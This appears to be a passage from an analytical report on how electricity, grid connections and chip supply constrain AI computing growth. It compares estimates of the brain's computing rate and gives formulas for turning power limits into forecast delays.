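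Nearly 6 gigawatts of data center capacity opened in 2025, a record, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and a Sightline analyst expected 2026 to exceed it. If half of the 16 gigawatts planned for 2026 arrives late, the remaining 8 will still be about a third more than opened in 2025.

The later counts add little. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports a July outlook from the company Currence, but its numbers of projects and gigawatts match Sightline's, so it is probably the same survey. *Good News* (CleanTechnica, 2026) relays a count for 2027, with 6.3 gigawatts under construction out of 21.5 announced. Sightline found about the same share for 2026, but builders of the 2027 projects had more time left.

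The consultancy Wood Mackenzie tracks a much larger set of US projects. The American Public Power Association reports Wood Mackenzie's count for early 2026 as 331 gigawatts, with about 40% under active development, up from 241 gigawatts and 33% in an earlier count. New projects added only 36 gigawatts in the quarter between the two counts, so some of the increase must come from revisions or wider coverage. The quarterly figures also change after publication. Munis (2026) reported that developers added 25 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025, but the later report implies about 44, so one quarter of such data isn't enough to infer a slowdown.

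### Grid queues, transformers and gas

In several metropolitan areas, a new data centre now has to wait 7 to 10 years for a grid connection, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The queues are long partly because developers can file requests for projects they may never build. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large customers, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. Data centres accounted for more than 87% of these requests. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 gigawatts as phantom demand, which leaves about 46 gigawatts of serious data-centre requests, still more than half of the state's record peak.

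Texas has tried to discourage speculative requests with Senate Bill 6, which requires large customers to show that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a grid study and accept cuts to their supply when the grid is short of power. New speculative requests then began to slow. Elsewhere, even counts limited to firmer requests far exceed any forecast of use. Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026) puts utilities' "high confidence" commitments to large customers at 303 gigawatts, about six times EPRI's projection for AI in 2030.

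New power plants also have to queue for grid connections. S&P Global cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data showing that developers withdrew more than 750 gigawatts of proposed plants from connection queues in 2025 and added 600 gigawatts.

A finished building may also have to wait for transformers and other electrical equipment. Some transformer parts now take three to five years to arrive, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, and several major manufacturers have sold their main products three to four years ahead. Buyers reserve places in these queues with advance payments, which favours rich companies. Manufacturers need two or three years to expand production.

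| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Build a gigawatt-scale data centre | 2 years or less |
| Build a gas or solar plant | under 2 years |
| Expand production of electrical equipment | 2–3 years |
| Obtain scarce transformer parts | 3–5 years |
| Connect a new power plant to the grid | 5 years |
| Connect a data centre in a crowded area | 7–10 years |
| Build a transmission line | 10 years |

The building time comes from Epoch AI (2025), and the times for power plants and transmission lines from Epoch AI's 2024 study. Developers can build a data centre and a gas plant several years faster than they can get a grid connection in a crowded area, so many now plan to generate their own electricity. In Sightline's database, sites that rely wholly or partly on their own power make up fewer than 10% of projects but nearly half of the planned capacity.

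Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 developers had plans for 189 gigawatts of gas generation at US data centres, roughly twice as much as six months earlier. The United States added a net 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year from 2000 to 2010, and at that pace the planned capacity would take seven and a half years to build. Jenny Martos of Global Energy Monitor, who wrote the underlying report, said it was nearly impossible to guess which proposals had a real chance.

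On-site generation avoids the wait for a grid connection but can face other delays. At an Oracle site in New Mexico, the developers planned to use gas turbines but withdrew their applications after trouble with air-pollution permits. They switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas from a new pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029.

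### Is power really the scarcest input?

Meta's engineers say that power has overtaken chip supply as the main constraint on their clusters, but four researchers at Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people think.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. EPRI estimates that $371 billion of investment buys about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity, or $37 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt used continuously for five years at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $3.8 billion, about a tenth as much. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost of computing by only about 9%. A gas plant costs about $0.9 billion per gigawatt to build, or $2.5 billion if it captures most of its carbon dioxide.

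In a 2024 study, Epoch AI made a less favourable calculation. If developers paid for new gas plants with carbon capture and for the electricity from them, power would add 20% to the cost of H100s. Epoch AI expected this figure to reach 40% by 2030, because the price of computation would fall faster than the energy it uses, so each dollar spent on GPUs would buy chips needing twice as much power. EPRI assumes that price and energy use fall at similar rates, which would keep the figure about constant. Even at 40%, a developer that can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

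If a gigawatt of equipment with a five-year life sits idle for a year for lack of power, its owner loses about $7.4 billion of its value, almost ten times the cost of a year's electricity. Developers therefore have good reason to pay extra for on-site generation that starts a year sooner. But paying more can't always shorten a permit review or get a transformer from a factory that has already sold its next three years of output.

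Meta's plan to run more GPUs at reduced power is weaker evidence of a power shortage than it seems. The company planned 86,000 GPUs at reduced power instead of 74,000 at full power, for about 10% more computing on the same site. At $35,000 each, the additional 12,000 GPUs would cost $420 million. Getting the same gain at full power would take 7,400 more GPUs, at $259 million, and another 15 megawatts. Meta was in effect willing to pay about $160 million more to avoid needing those 15 megawatts, or $11,000 per kilowatt. This is more than four times the cost of a gas plant, but near the bottom of Turyshev's range of $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt for a data centre without its chips, so a developer with plenty of electricity might have made the same choice to save on buildings.

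Chipmakers have had shortages too. According to Epoch AI's 2024 study, manufacturers had already sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside an accelerator's processor) that they would make until 2026. SK Hynix, the leading supplier, expected demand to grow 60% a year. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was also short of capacity for packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, but planned to more than double it within 2024, far faster than a utility can build a transmission line. These figures are too old to show which input is scarcer in 2026, but they suggest that packaging shortages can ease sooner than grid shortages.

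Whether power or chips limit computing can also differ between one company and the whole industry. An operator with a full site and no new grid connection can't use more chips, however many TSMC makes. If memory makers have sold everything they can produce, another gigawatt of power for one developer mostly changes where the available chips go. Forecasts of the industry's total computing should use whichever supply grows more slowly, but Epoch AI's 2024 ranges overlap too much to show which one that is.

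### A delay or a limit

If every project opens a year late, growth happens a year later but at the same rate, whereas if delays keep getting longer, growth slows. Suppose power at the largest site was planned to grow 2.3-fold a year, but the delay lengthens by three months for each planned year. Five planned years of growth then take six and a quarter years, and the annual rate falls to about 1.9-fold.

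So far the evidence mostly points to delays of the first kind. The largest sites have kept growing at close to the earlier rate, and more capacity opened in 2025 than in any earlier year. Long queues for grid connections and transformers could still slow later projects, because sites that opened in 2025 secured their power and equipment years earlier.

EPRI's own projections give a stronger reason to expect slower growth. The largest training run used about 2% of US AI capacity in 2025 and would use 8 to 32% of a 50-gigawatt total in 2030. At the middle rate, the run's power grows 2.6-fold a year while the total grows about 1.6-fold, so the largest run would need all US AI capacity by about 2033, leaving none for other developers or for users of existing models. Linking every site in the country could postpone the slowdown until then, but after that the largest run could grow only as fast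 as the total.

The table shows what slower growth in power would do to training computation, if efficiency keeps rising 42% a year and run length 15%.

| Growth in power per year | Growth in training computation per year |
|---|---|
| 2.6-fold, EPRI's middle projection for the largest run | 4.2-fold |
| 1.6-fold, roughly EPRI's projection for all US AI capacity | 2.6-fold |
| 1.15-fold, the 2024 study's assumption for all US data centres | 1.9-fold |
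| None | 1.6-fold |

Even with no growth in power, computation would keep increasing while chips improved and runs got longer. But longer runs would stop adding to the increase after a few years. The 42% also includes a one-time gain from the switch to 8-bit numbers.

The United States has about 1,300 gigawatts of generating capacity, so 50 gigawatts for AI is a plausible target. If the country then added 25 gigawatts a year, as it did during the gas boom of the 2000s, and all of it went to AI, AI's capacity would grow 50% in the first year but only 17% in the fifth. A forecaster who expects construction at a steady pace should therefore let the growth rate fall each year, even if the grid never reaches a fixed maximum.

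## Estimates of human-level computing taken from the brain

A forecast that extends a trend in computing speed also needs a target speed. Researchers have estimated the brain-equivalent, the number of operations per second that would match a human brain, from the eye, from nerve cells and from the brain's energy use. Their estimates differ by factors of thousands and sometimes millions, far more than any loss of speed from heat or power caps.

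### Moravec's forecast

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs do a similar job. The retina sends its output through about a million nerve fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

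1 million fibres × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina's processing would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS in two ways. First, he compared it with IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and played chess like a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate measurement of that fraction. Second, he estimated the brain's memory. At one byte per synapse (a connection between nerve cells), its 100 trillion synapses would hold 100 million megabytes.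 Computers usually have about one megabyte per MIPS, which again gives 100 million MIPS. But that ratio reflects what computer buyers find convenient, and brains need not have the same one.

The estimate depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neuron count instead of volume would have given 1 million MIPS, which the fastest supercomputers of 1998 already exceeded.

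To estimate when humanlike machines would arrive, Moravec plotted the computing power that $1,000 had bought since 1900, because he thought such machines would make economic sense only at about that price. Computing power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. AI programs in 1998 typically ran on 500 MIPS, so they needed 17.6 more doublings to reach his estimate for the brain. Those doublings would take until about 2016 at the fastest of these rates, 2024 at the middle one and 2033 at the slowest, and Moravec predicted that humanlike machines would arrive in the 2020s.

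Moravec's calculation has no term for power or cooling. The essay mentions heat only as one of several problems that engineers had wrongly feared. In the mid-1970s they warned that chips would soon produce too much heat to remove, and then solved the problem with lower voltages and better heat sinks. Moravec expected the industry to keep finding such solutions, including new components that switch by quantum interference and use much less power. Those components never replaced ordinary transistors, and within about seven years of the essay, chipmakers could lower the voltage little further.

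A home computer has to run from a wall socket, however, so Moravec's forecast depended on a large gain in energy efficiency. At the efficiency of ASCI Red, the leading supercomputer of 1997, 10¹⁴ operations per second would have drawn 43 megawatts. Doing the same work on 500 watts required an almost 90,000-fold gain. The industry has since achieved this, at least for lower-precision arithmetic. An H100 running at its data-sheet speed needs about 70 watts for 10¹⁴ operations per second, though on 16-bit numbers instead of the 64-bit numbers that supercomputers use.

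### Forecasts based on price

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. His estimate doesn't include power either. Grace (2015), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, compared such estimates by price. She estimated that one FLOP/s of computing cost about 10⁻¹³ dollars an hour. At that price, Moravec's figure, which she converted to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, would cost $3 an hour, and Kurzweil's would cost $1,000.

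Grace expected prices to fall tenfold every four years, so Kurzweil's brain-equivalent would cost $100 an hour by 2019, about as much as a well-paid worker. She also questioned Moravec's $1,000 threshold. A machine that replaced a worker for three years would be worth about $1 million, so someone would buy it long before its price fell to $1,000. At her rate, raising the threshold a thousandfold moves the predicted date about 12 years earlier.

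AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) turned this approach into a formula:

years until human-level hardware = log(H / C) / log(R)

AI Impacts estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A person paid $100 an hour around the clock for three years costs $2.6 million, so a machine matching the brain would cost no more than that person once hardware provided 4 to 130 billion FLOP/s per dollar. If hardware provided 0.3 to 30 billion FLOP/s per dollar at the time of the estimate, and that figure grew by a factor of 1.16 to 1.78 each year, it would reach the required level between 14 years before the estimate and 41 years after it. AI Impacts settled on a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later.

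The $2.6 million in the formula is a purchase price, so the formula includes power and cooling only as far as they affect the price of the hardware. It omits the electricity bill, which could be large. At the efficiency of Summit, the leading supercomputer of 2018, even 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have used 670 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $67 an hour, two thirds of the assumed wage. H100s at their peak speed would use 7 kilowatts for the same computation, or 70 cents an hour, so omitting electricity matters much less in a forecast about accelerators.

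### Carlsmith's four methods

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn how many are enough to build one. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but the minimum might be far lower with a better design.

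| Method | What it uses | Estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | The cost of modelling signals between neurons | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from the retina | Moravec's vision programs | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Functional, from the retina | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | Image-recognition networks | up to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | The brain's energy use and Landauer's limit | at most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
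| Communication | How fast signals travel between parts of the brain | from under 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith gives the most weight to the mechanistic method. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a signal 0.1 to 1 times per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A separate estimate of the computation that determines when 10¹¹ neurons fire, at 100 to 1 million FLOP/s each, gives the same range. Learning might roughly double the total, if brains learn about as efficiently as artificial networks do.

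The functional method follows Moravec's approach but uses newer evidence. The retina detects edges and movement, but it can also, for example, anticipate motion and adjust to light levels. Neural networks that predict its output need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence for a higher estimate, because nobody has shown that reproducing the retina's functions requires such large networks.

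For the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes images, Carlsmith starts from an artificial neural network that uses 10⁹ operations to classify one picture. A person can recognise about ten pictures a second, and the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that rate. His middle assumptions are that this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, and that human-level recognition needs 100 times as much computing as the network uses. These give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, but he calls the assumed numbers "very made-up".

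The two communication estimates differ by a factor of at least 100. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the project, thought that an NVIDIA V100 GPU, which runs at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, could move information at least as well as the brain. AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers and estimated 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

Joseph Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ covers about 13 doublings, so a forecaster who assumes that computing doubles every year can shift the predicted date by about 13 years by choosing a different end of the range.

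### The limit method

At body temperature, Landauer's limit on the heat from erasing one bit is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, so:

20 / (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) calculates that the brain can erase at most 1.6 × 10²² bits per second. This limit is too high because he used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, less than half the correct value.

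The maximum number of FLOP/s that an ideal computer could perform on the same 20 watts depends on how many bits each operation erases. Carlsmith's summary for Open Philanthropy puts the maximum at 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erases one bit, and about 10²¹ if it erases 8. With the arithmetic circuits in current chips, which erase hundreds of bits per operation, the maximum would be about 10¹⁹.

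Each of these is a maximum for a computer. Using one as a maximum for the brain's needs requires another assumption. Let n be the number of floating-point operations that a computer needs to reproduce the work the brain does for each bit it erases. Then:

FLOP/s needed ≤ 7 × 10²¹ × n

The bound of 7 × 10²¹ holds only if n is at most 1. No physical law guarantees this, because a reversible process can carry out a long calculation while erasing very little, and a computer might need many operations to reproduce that calculation.

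One of Sandberg's examples shows that n could be large. In a simple mathematical model, networks of neurons lose about one bit of information per spike (the electrical pulse a neuron sends when it fires). With 10¹¹ neurons firing about once a second, the brain would lose about 10¹¹ bits per second. If a computer needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to match the brain, it would perform about 10,000 operations for each bit the brain loses.

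The brain wastes much more energy than that model implies. Sandberg cites an estimate of 10⁻¹⁴ joules for passing one signal across a synapse, more than 3 million times Landauer's limit. At most about 10¹⁵ such signals occur each second, so matching the brain would take 10²¹ FLOP/s only if reproducing each signal took a million operations. Carlsmith finds arguments based on the brain's hardware more convincing than those based on the information it loses. He thinks the true requirement is probably below 10²¹ FLOP/s, but doesn't regard that upper bound as proven.

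Even a proven bound would help a forecaster little, because a maximum of 10²¹ is a million times Carlsmith's central estimate, a difference of 20 doublings.

### Is the brain close to the practical limit?

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain's energy efficiency affects how hardware will progress once machines match it. If practical limits allow computers a million times as efficient as the brain, hardware can keep improving for perhaps two more decades after that. If the brain is already near those limits, engineers will have made most of the possible gains by then, and further progress will be slower.

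Cannell calculates the least energy that the brain's wiring and synapses could use. A reliable signal needs about 0.1 to 1 electronvolt (1 electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) for every nanometre or so it travels. At the rate neurons send signals, all the brain's wiring would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell treats a synapse as a tiny device that multiplies with up to 8-bit precision by moving about 100,000 charged particles, and estimates that all the synapses together would need at least another 0.1 to 1 watt. He estimates that the brain uses about 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times the combined minimum.

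*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* makes three technical objections:

- A reliable bit may need 1 electronvolt to represent it, but a computer can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. It has to lose only about 0.02 electronvolts.
- Cannell's analogue multiplication costs about 6,000 electronvolts. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers for 0.32.
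- Moving information has no minimum energy cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for free.

Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which don't recover the energy of their bits. Light could carry signals with little loss, but he considered optical parts too large to replace the short wires on a chip, and superconducting wires impractical. He agreed that he should always have said "limits for conventional computation".

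Ho and colleagues' estimate of what ordinary chips could achieve supports that narrower claim. Their central estimate of the maximum efficiency for 8-bit work is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or about 5,200 electronvolts per operation, which is close to Cannell's 6,000. The agreement may be partly luck, because their estimate could easily be off by a factor of five. But it suggests that Cannell's figure is reasonable as an engineering limit, though thousands of times too high as a physical one.

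How the brain compares with that engineering limit depends on which estimate of its computing one accepts. The table shows three estimates divided by the brain's 20 watts, alongside the peak 8-bit speed per watt of NVIDIA's Rubin and the ceiling for 8-bit work.

| Brain-equivalent (FLOP/s) | Brain's operations per joule | Brain compared with Rubin | Ceiling compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
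| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 15–19 times less efficient | 2,400 times more efficient |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 5–7 times more efficient | 24 times more efficient |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 520–660 times more efficient | 4 times less efficient |

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, which Cannell also finds reasonable, conventional chips could become 24 times as efficient as the brain. Their efficiency could then double between four and five times after matching the brain's, while a million-fold gain would require about 20 doublings. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, conventional chips would never match its efficiency.

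Commenters on the reply raised the more practical objection that a developer who can't make chips more efficient can still buy more of them. Cannell answered that chip factories can't quickly multiply their output. In that case, the limit on efficiency matters less than the supply of chips and electricity.

### Simulating a brain and matching its work

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argue that current semiconductor technology is a "significant if not insurmountable" barrier to artificial general intelligence. They propose an "Erasi equation" for the energy a superintelligence would need and conclude that current computer architectures are highly unlikely to produce one in the foreseeable future. They think imitating biology more closely, or some other new technology, might remove the barrier.

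An argument based on the energy needed to simulate a brain depends on how detailed the simulation is. Grace cites a 2008 study by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that estimated the computing needed at several levels of detail. The table also includes Carlsmith's estimates of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities, and converts all the estimates to power, assuming the H100's peak efficiency. A working cluster would need several times as much power.

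| What the computer does | FLOP/s | Power | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the brain's abilities, central estimate | 10¹⁵ | 700 W | $0.07 |
| Match them, top of the main range | 10¹⁷ | 70 kW | $7 |
| Simulate a network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 0.7 MW | $70 |
| Simulate the neurons' electrical behaviour in detail | 10²² | 7 GW | $700,000 |
| Simulate the brain's metabolism as well | 10²⁵ | 7 TW | $700 million |

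The most detailed simulation in the table would use twice the average output of all the world's power stations. Carlsmith also mentions an estimate of 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s for a simulation of the brain's molecules. At the H100's efficiency, that would take more power than the Earth receives from sunlight. Simulating a brain in such detail is therefore impractical, but a machine doesn't have to simulate a brain to perform the same tasks.

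Carlsmith uses the V100, a chip whose performance is known, to show how counting components can overestimate computing power. The V100 has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about 1 billion cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high. Nobody knows whether counting synapses leads to a similar error for the brain.

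Sandberg compares two models of a neuron. A standard one takes 1,200 operations to simulate one millisecond, while a simpler one that produces similar behaviour takes 13. The choice of model alone changes the energy needed by a factor of about 90. A computer can also do some tasks without anything like a neuron. It can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour.

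Sandberg was answering the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who claimed in 2015 that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. The brain uses about 10 watts, so Krauss reasoned that efficiency had to double 40 times, which would take 120 years at three years per doubling. Sandberg calculated that 10 terawatts implied computers of only average efficiency performing 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is more than most estimates for the brain.

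The same calculation gives 40 kilowatts instead of 10 terawatts with Carlsmith's central estimate and the best GPU that Sandberg mentions. The brain-equivalent accounts for a factor of 400,000 in this 250-million-fold difference, and the choice of computer for about 600. Sandberg objected to Krauss's three-year doubling time and used Koomey's original, faster trend, but Krauss's figure was closer to the rate since 2000.

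### How much power a machine can afford to use

Krauss's forecast would be wrong even if his 10 terawatts were right, because it assumes that human-level computing won't arrive until a computer uses no more power than a brain. A computer can use far more power, since its owner can buy electricity, while a brain is limited to the energy its owner gets from food. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, $100 an hour pays for a megawatt, which is 50,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Even if hardware takes up nine tenths of that budget, the remaining $10 buys 100 kilowatts.

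Cannell accepts this point, although he thinks the brain is highly efficient. He considers a computer that reads 10¹⁵ bits of stored connections from memory a hundred times a second. Moving those bits three centimetres would take 300 kilowatts. If a thousand copies of the same model share each read, the power falls to 300 watts per copy, as serving many users at once reduces memory traffic in text generation. He estimates a total of 1 kilowatt or less per copy, which would cost at most ten cents an hour.

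Power could still limit how many copies run at once. One billion copies at 1 kilowatt each would need 1,000 gigawatts, more than three quarters of US generating capacity, and several billion would need as much electricity as the world now produces. Cannell, however, writes that the world could support billions of copies without dramatically increasing its total power production.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) includes energy efficiency in its forecast. It estimates that if a machine can do human work with a thousandth of the brain's computing, chips must improve 100-fold in both manufacturing cost and energy efficiency to compete with human wages. If the machine needs only a ten-thousandth, a tenfold improvement is enough. A machine that needed as much computing as the brain would therefore be about 100,000 times too expensive.

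A 100,000-fold gap implies that matching the brain takes a great deal of computing. At 2023 prices, $25 to $100 an hour paid for 20 to 80 H100s and their electricity, or 2 to 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at peak. Multiplying by 100,000 gives 2 to 8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith sees less than a 10% chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹ to match the brain. At his central estimate, hardware that cost little more than a dollar an hour in 2023 would be enough. The two forecasts differ mainly in their estimates for the brain and very little in their assumptions about chips or power plants.

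### The forecasts seen from 2026

The hardware forecasts have held up fairly well. Moravec expected supercomputers to pass his estimate of the brain's computing speed within a decade, and the first petaflop machine exceeded it tenfold in 2008. He expected $1,000 to buy the same speed before 2030. At the H100's 2023 price, $1,000 bought 3.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That meets his target under Grace's conversion, but falls short by a factor of three if one operation counts as one instruction. However, the $1,000 is a share of the price of a $30,000 accelerator doing 16-bit arithmetic, and Moravec meant a complete home computer.

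By 2009 Moravec was more cautious. Grace quotes him as saying that home computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS and would need another 20 or 30 years to close the gap with the human brain. His original date looks more accurate than the revised one, because accelerators kept improving after heat stopped clock rates from rising.

Grace's price forecast also did well. She expected Kurzweil's brain-equivalent to cost $100 an hour by 2019. In 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000, and at that price the hardware for 10¹⁶ FLOP/s cost $38 an hour when spread over three years. In 2023 the H100 offered 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar, which is well above the bottom of the range that AI Impacts' forecast treated as human-level and a quarter of the top. By its lower estimates, human-level hardware was already available.

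The first petaflop machine reached Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing in 2008, but nobody had software that could make it do what a person does. Grace had noted that if computers passed the human level without incident, that would be evidence against the view that hardware matters far more than software. A forecaster who expected human-level AI as soon as the largest computer matched Moravec's estimate for the brain would have been too early by well over a decade.

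Moravec expected machines to reach human-level abilities later than human-level hardware. In 1998 he predicted that they would match people at everything, including social interaction and hand-eye coordination, by about 2048. By 2026 language models could hold fluent conversations and write software, but robots still lacked the general dexterity of human hands.

He also foresaw that developers would train programs on large central computers and then copy them to smaller machines, but he underestimated the difference in size, suggesting that the training computers might have 1,000 times the computing power of a robot's own. A single H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, and the largest AI site in mid-2026 had the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s. A 100-day training run there would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take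 one H100 at peak speed more than 60,000 years. A shortage of electricity is therefore much more likely to delay the training of a human-level system than to prevent anyone from running one.

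## Models that turn a power limit into a date

If throughput grows by the same factor every year, it reaches a target after a time that depends on three numbers:

years to target = ln(H / R) / ln(g)

R is today's throughput, H is the target, g is the annual growth factor, and ln is the natural logarithm. AI Impacts used the same formula for the price of human-level hardware. A power limit can lower R or g, or stop growth before throughput reaches H.

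### What each kind of limit costs

Suppose throughput turns out to be lower than the forecaster thought by a factor k, and g stays the same. Then:

delay = ln(k) / ln(g)

At fivefold annual growth, slightly faster than EPRI's range for training computation, a threefold loss delays the target by 0.68 years, or about eight months. At 2.8-fold growth, the delay is 13 months. The target H does not appear in this formula, so a one-off deduction delays near and distant targets equally.

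Slower growth costs more the further away the target is. If the growth factor drops from g₁ to g₂:

delay = ln(H / R) × (1 / ln(g₂) − 1 / ln(g₁))

Throughput that grows fivefold a year takes 4.3 years to rise 1,000-fold. If site power only doubles each year and efficiency improves 1.4-fold, throughput grows 2.8-fold a year and the same rise takes 6.7 years. The delay is 2.4 years for a 1,000-fold rise, ten months for a tenfold rise and nearly five years for a millionfold rise.

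A slowdown that starts later does less damage. If growth continues at the old rate for s years, and the old trend would have reached the target after T years:

delay = (T − s) × (ln(g₁) / ln(g₂) − 1)

With two more years of fivefold growth before the slowdown, the delay for the 1,000-fold rise falls from 2.4 years to 1.3.

If the ceiling is below the target, throughput never reaches the target. A ceiling above the target causes a delay if growth slows gradually as it nears the ceiling, which is more realistic than growth at full speed until a sudden stop. With the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, the delay equals that of a one-off deduction with k = 1 / (1 − H/K), where K is the ceiling. If growth starts at fivefold a year, a target at a tenth of the ceiling arrives about three weeks late, a target at half the ceiling five months late, and a target at nine tenths 17 months late. A forecaster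 can therefore ignore a ceiling that is ten or more times the target.

Throughput can keep rising under a power ceiling, because chips can still become more efficient. Suppose one site can never get more than 10 gigawatts, which is 67 times the power of Meta's 150-megawatt cluster. A 1,000-fold rise in throughput then needs a 15-fold gain in efficiency. If efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year, that takes eight years, compared with 6.7 without the ceiling. The ceiling slows growth only in the last two years, and a developer could avoid the delay by linking several sites.

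### A forecast from the 83,000-GPU cluster

Meta's cluster has 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Each has a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Meta has not published the cluster's utilisation, so this example assumes 35%, close to what Llama 3 achieved over a whole training run:

83,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

In 100 days the cluster would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations and use 360 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, the cluster's sustained throughput equals that of about 73,000 brains. Its 150 megawatts works out to about 2 kilowatts per brain-equivalent, a hundred times what a brain uses.

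The 35% already includes any speed lost to Meta's power cap.

The table varies one input at a time. The third column shows how much each change affects the number of brain-equivalents a given electricity supply can run, and the last column converts that effect to time, assuming fivefold growth.

| Input | Range | Change in result | Shift in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-equivalent | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10,000-fold | 5.7 years |
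| Utilisation over the whole run | 14% to 37% | 2.6-fold | 7 months |
| Number format, at equal utilisation | 16-bit or 8-bit | 2-fold | 5 months |
| Site power | 150 or 180 MW | 1.2-fold | 6 weeks |
| GPU power limit | 960 or 1,200 W | 1.1-fold | 3 weeks |

The estimate of the brain's computing rate affects the result far more than the other four inputs do. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the cluster would run about 730 brain-equivalents at 207 kilowatts each. If it takes 10¹³, the cluster would run 7.3 million at 21 watts each, almost exactly what a real brain uses. If the five inputs vary independently, and each range covers the same share of its input's possible values, the brain estimate accounts for about 98% of the variance in the logarithm of the result. Better measurements of cooling or power caps would hardly narrow this forecast.

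A training forecast can use an earlier run as its baseline instead of the brain. If a developer performed a run of 6 × 10²⁶ operations in mid-2026, a run 1,000 times as large would arrive in late 2030 if training compute grew fivefold a year, or in early 2033 if it grew 2.8-fold. The date depends mostly on the growth rate. Using Beam's 14% utilisation for both runs would change their sizes but not the time between them.

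### Power as part of the price

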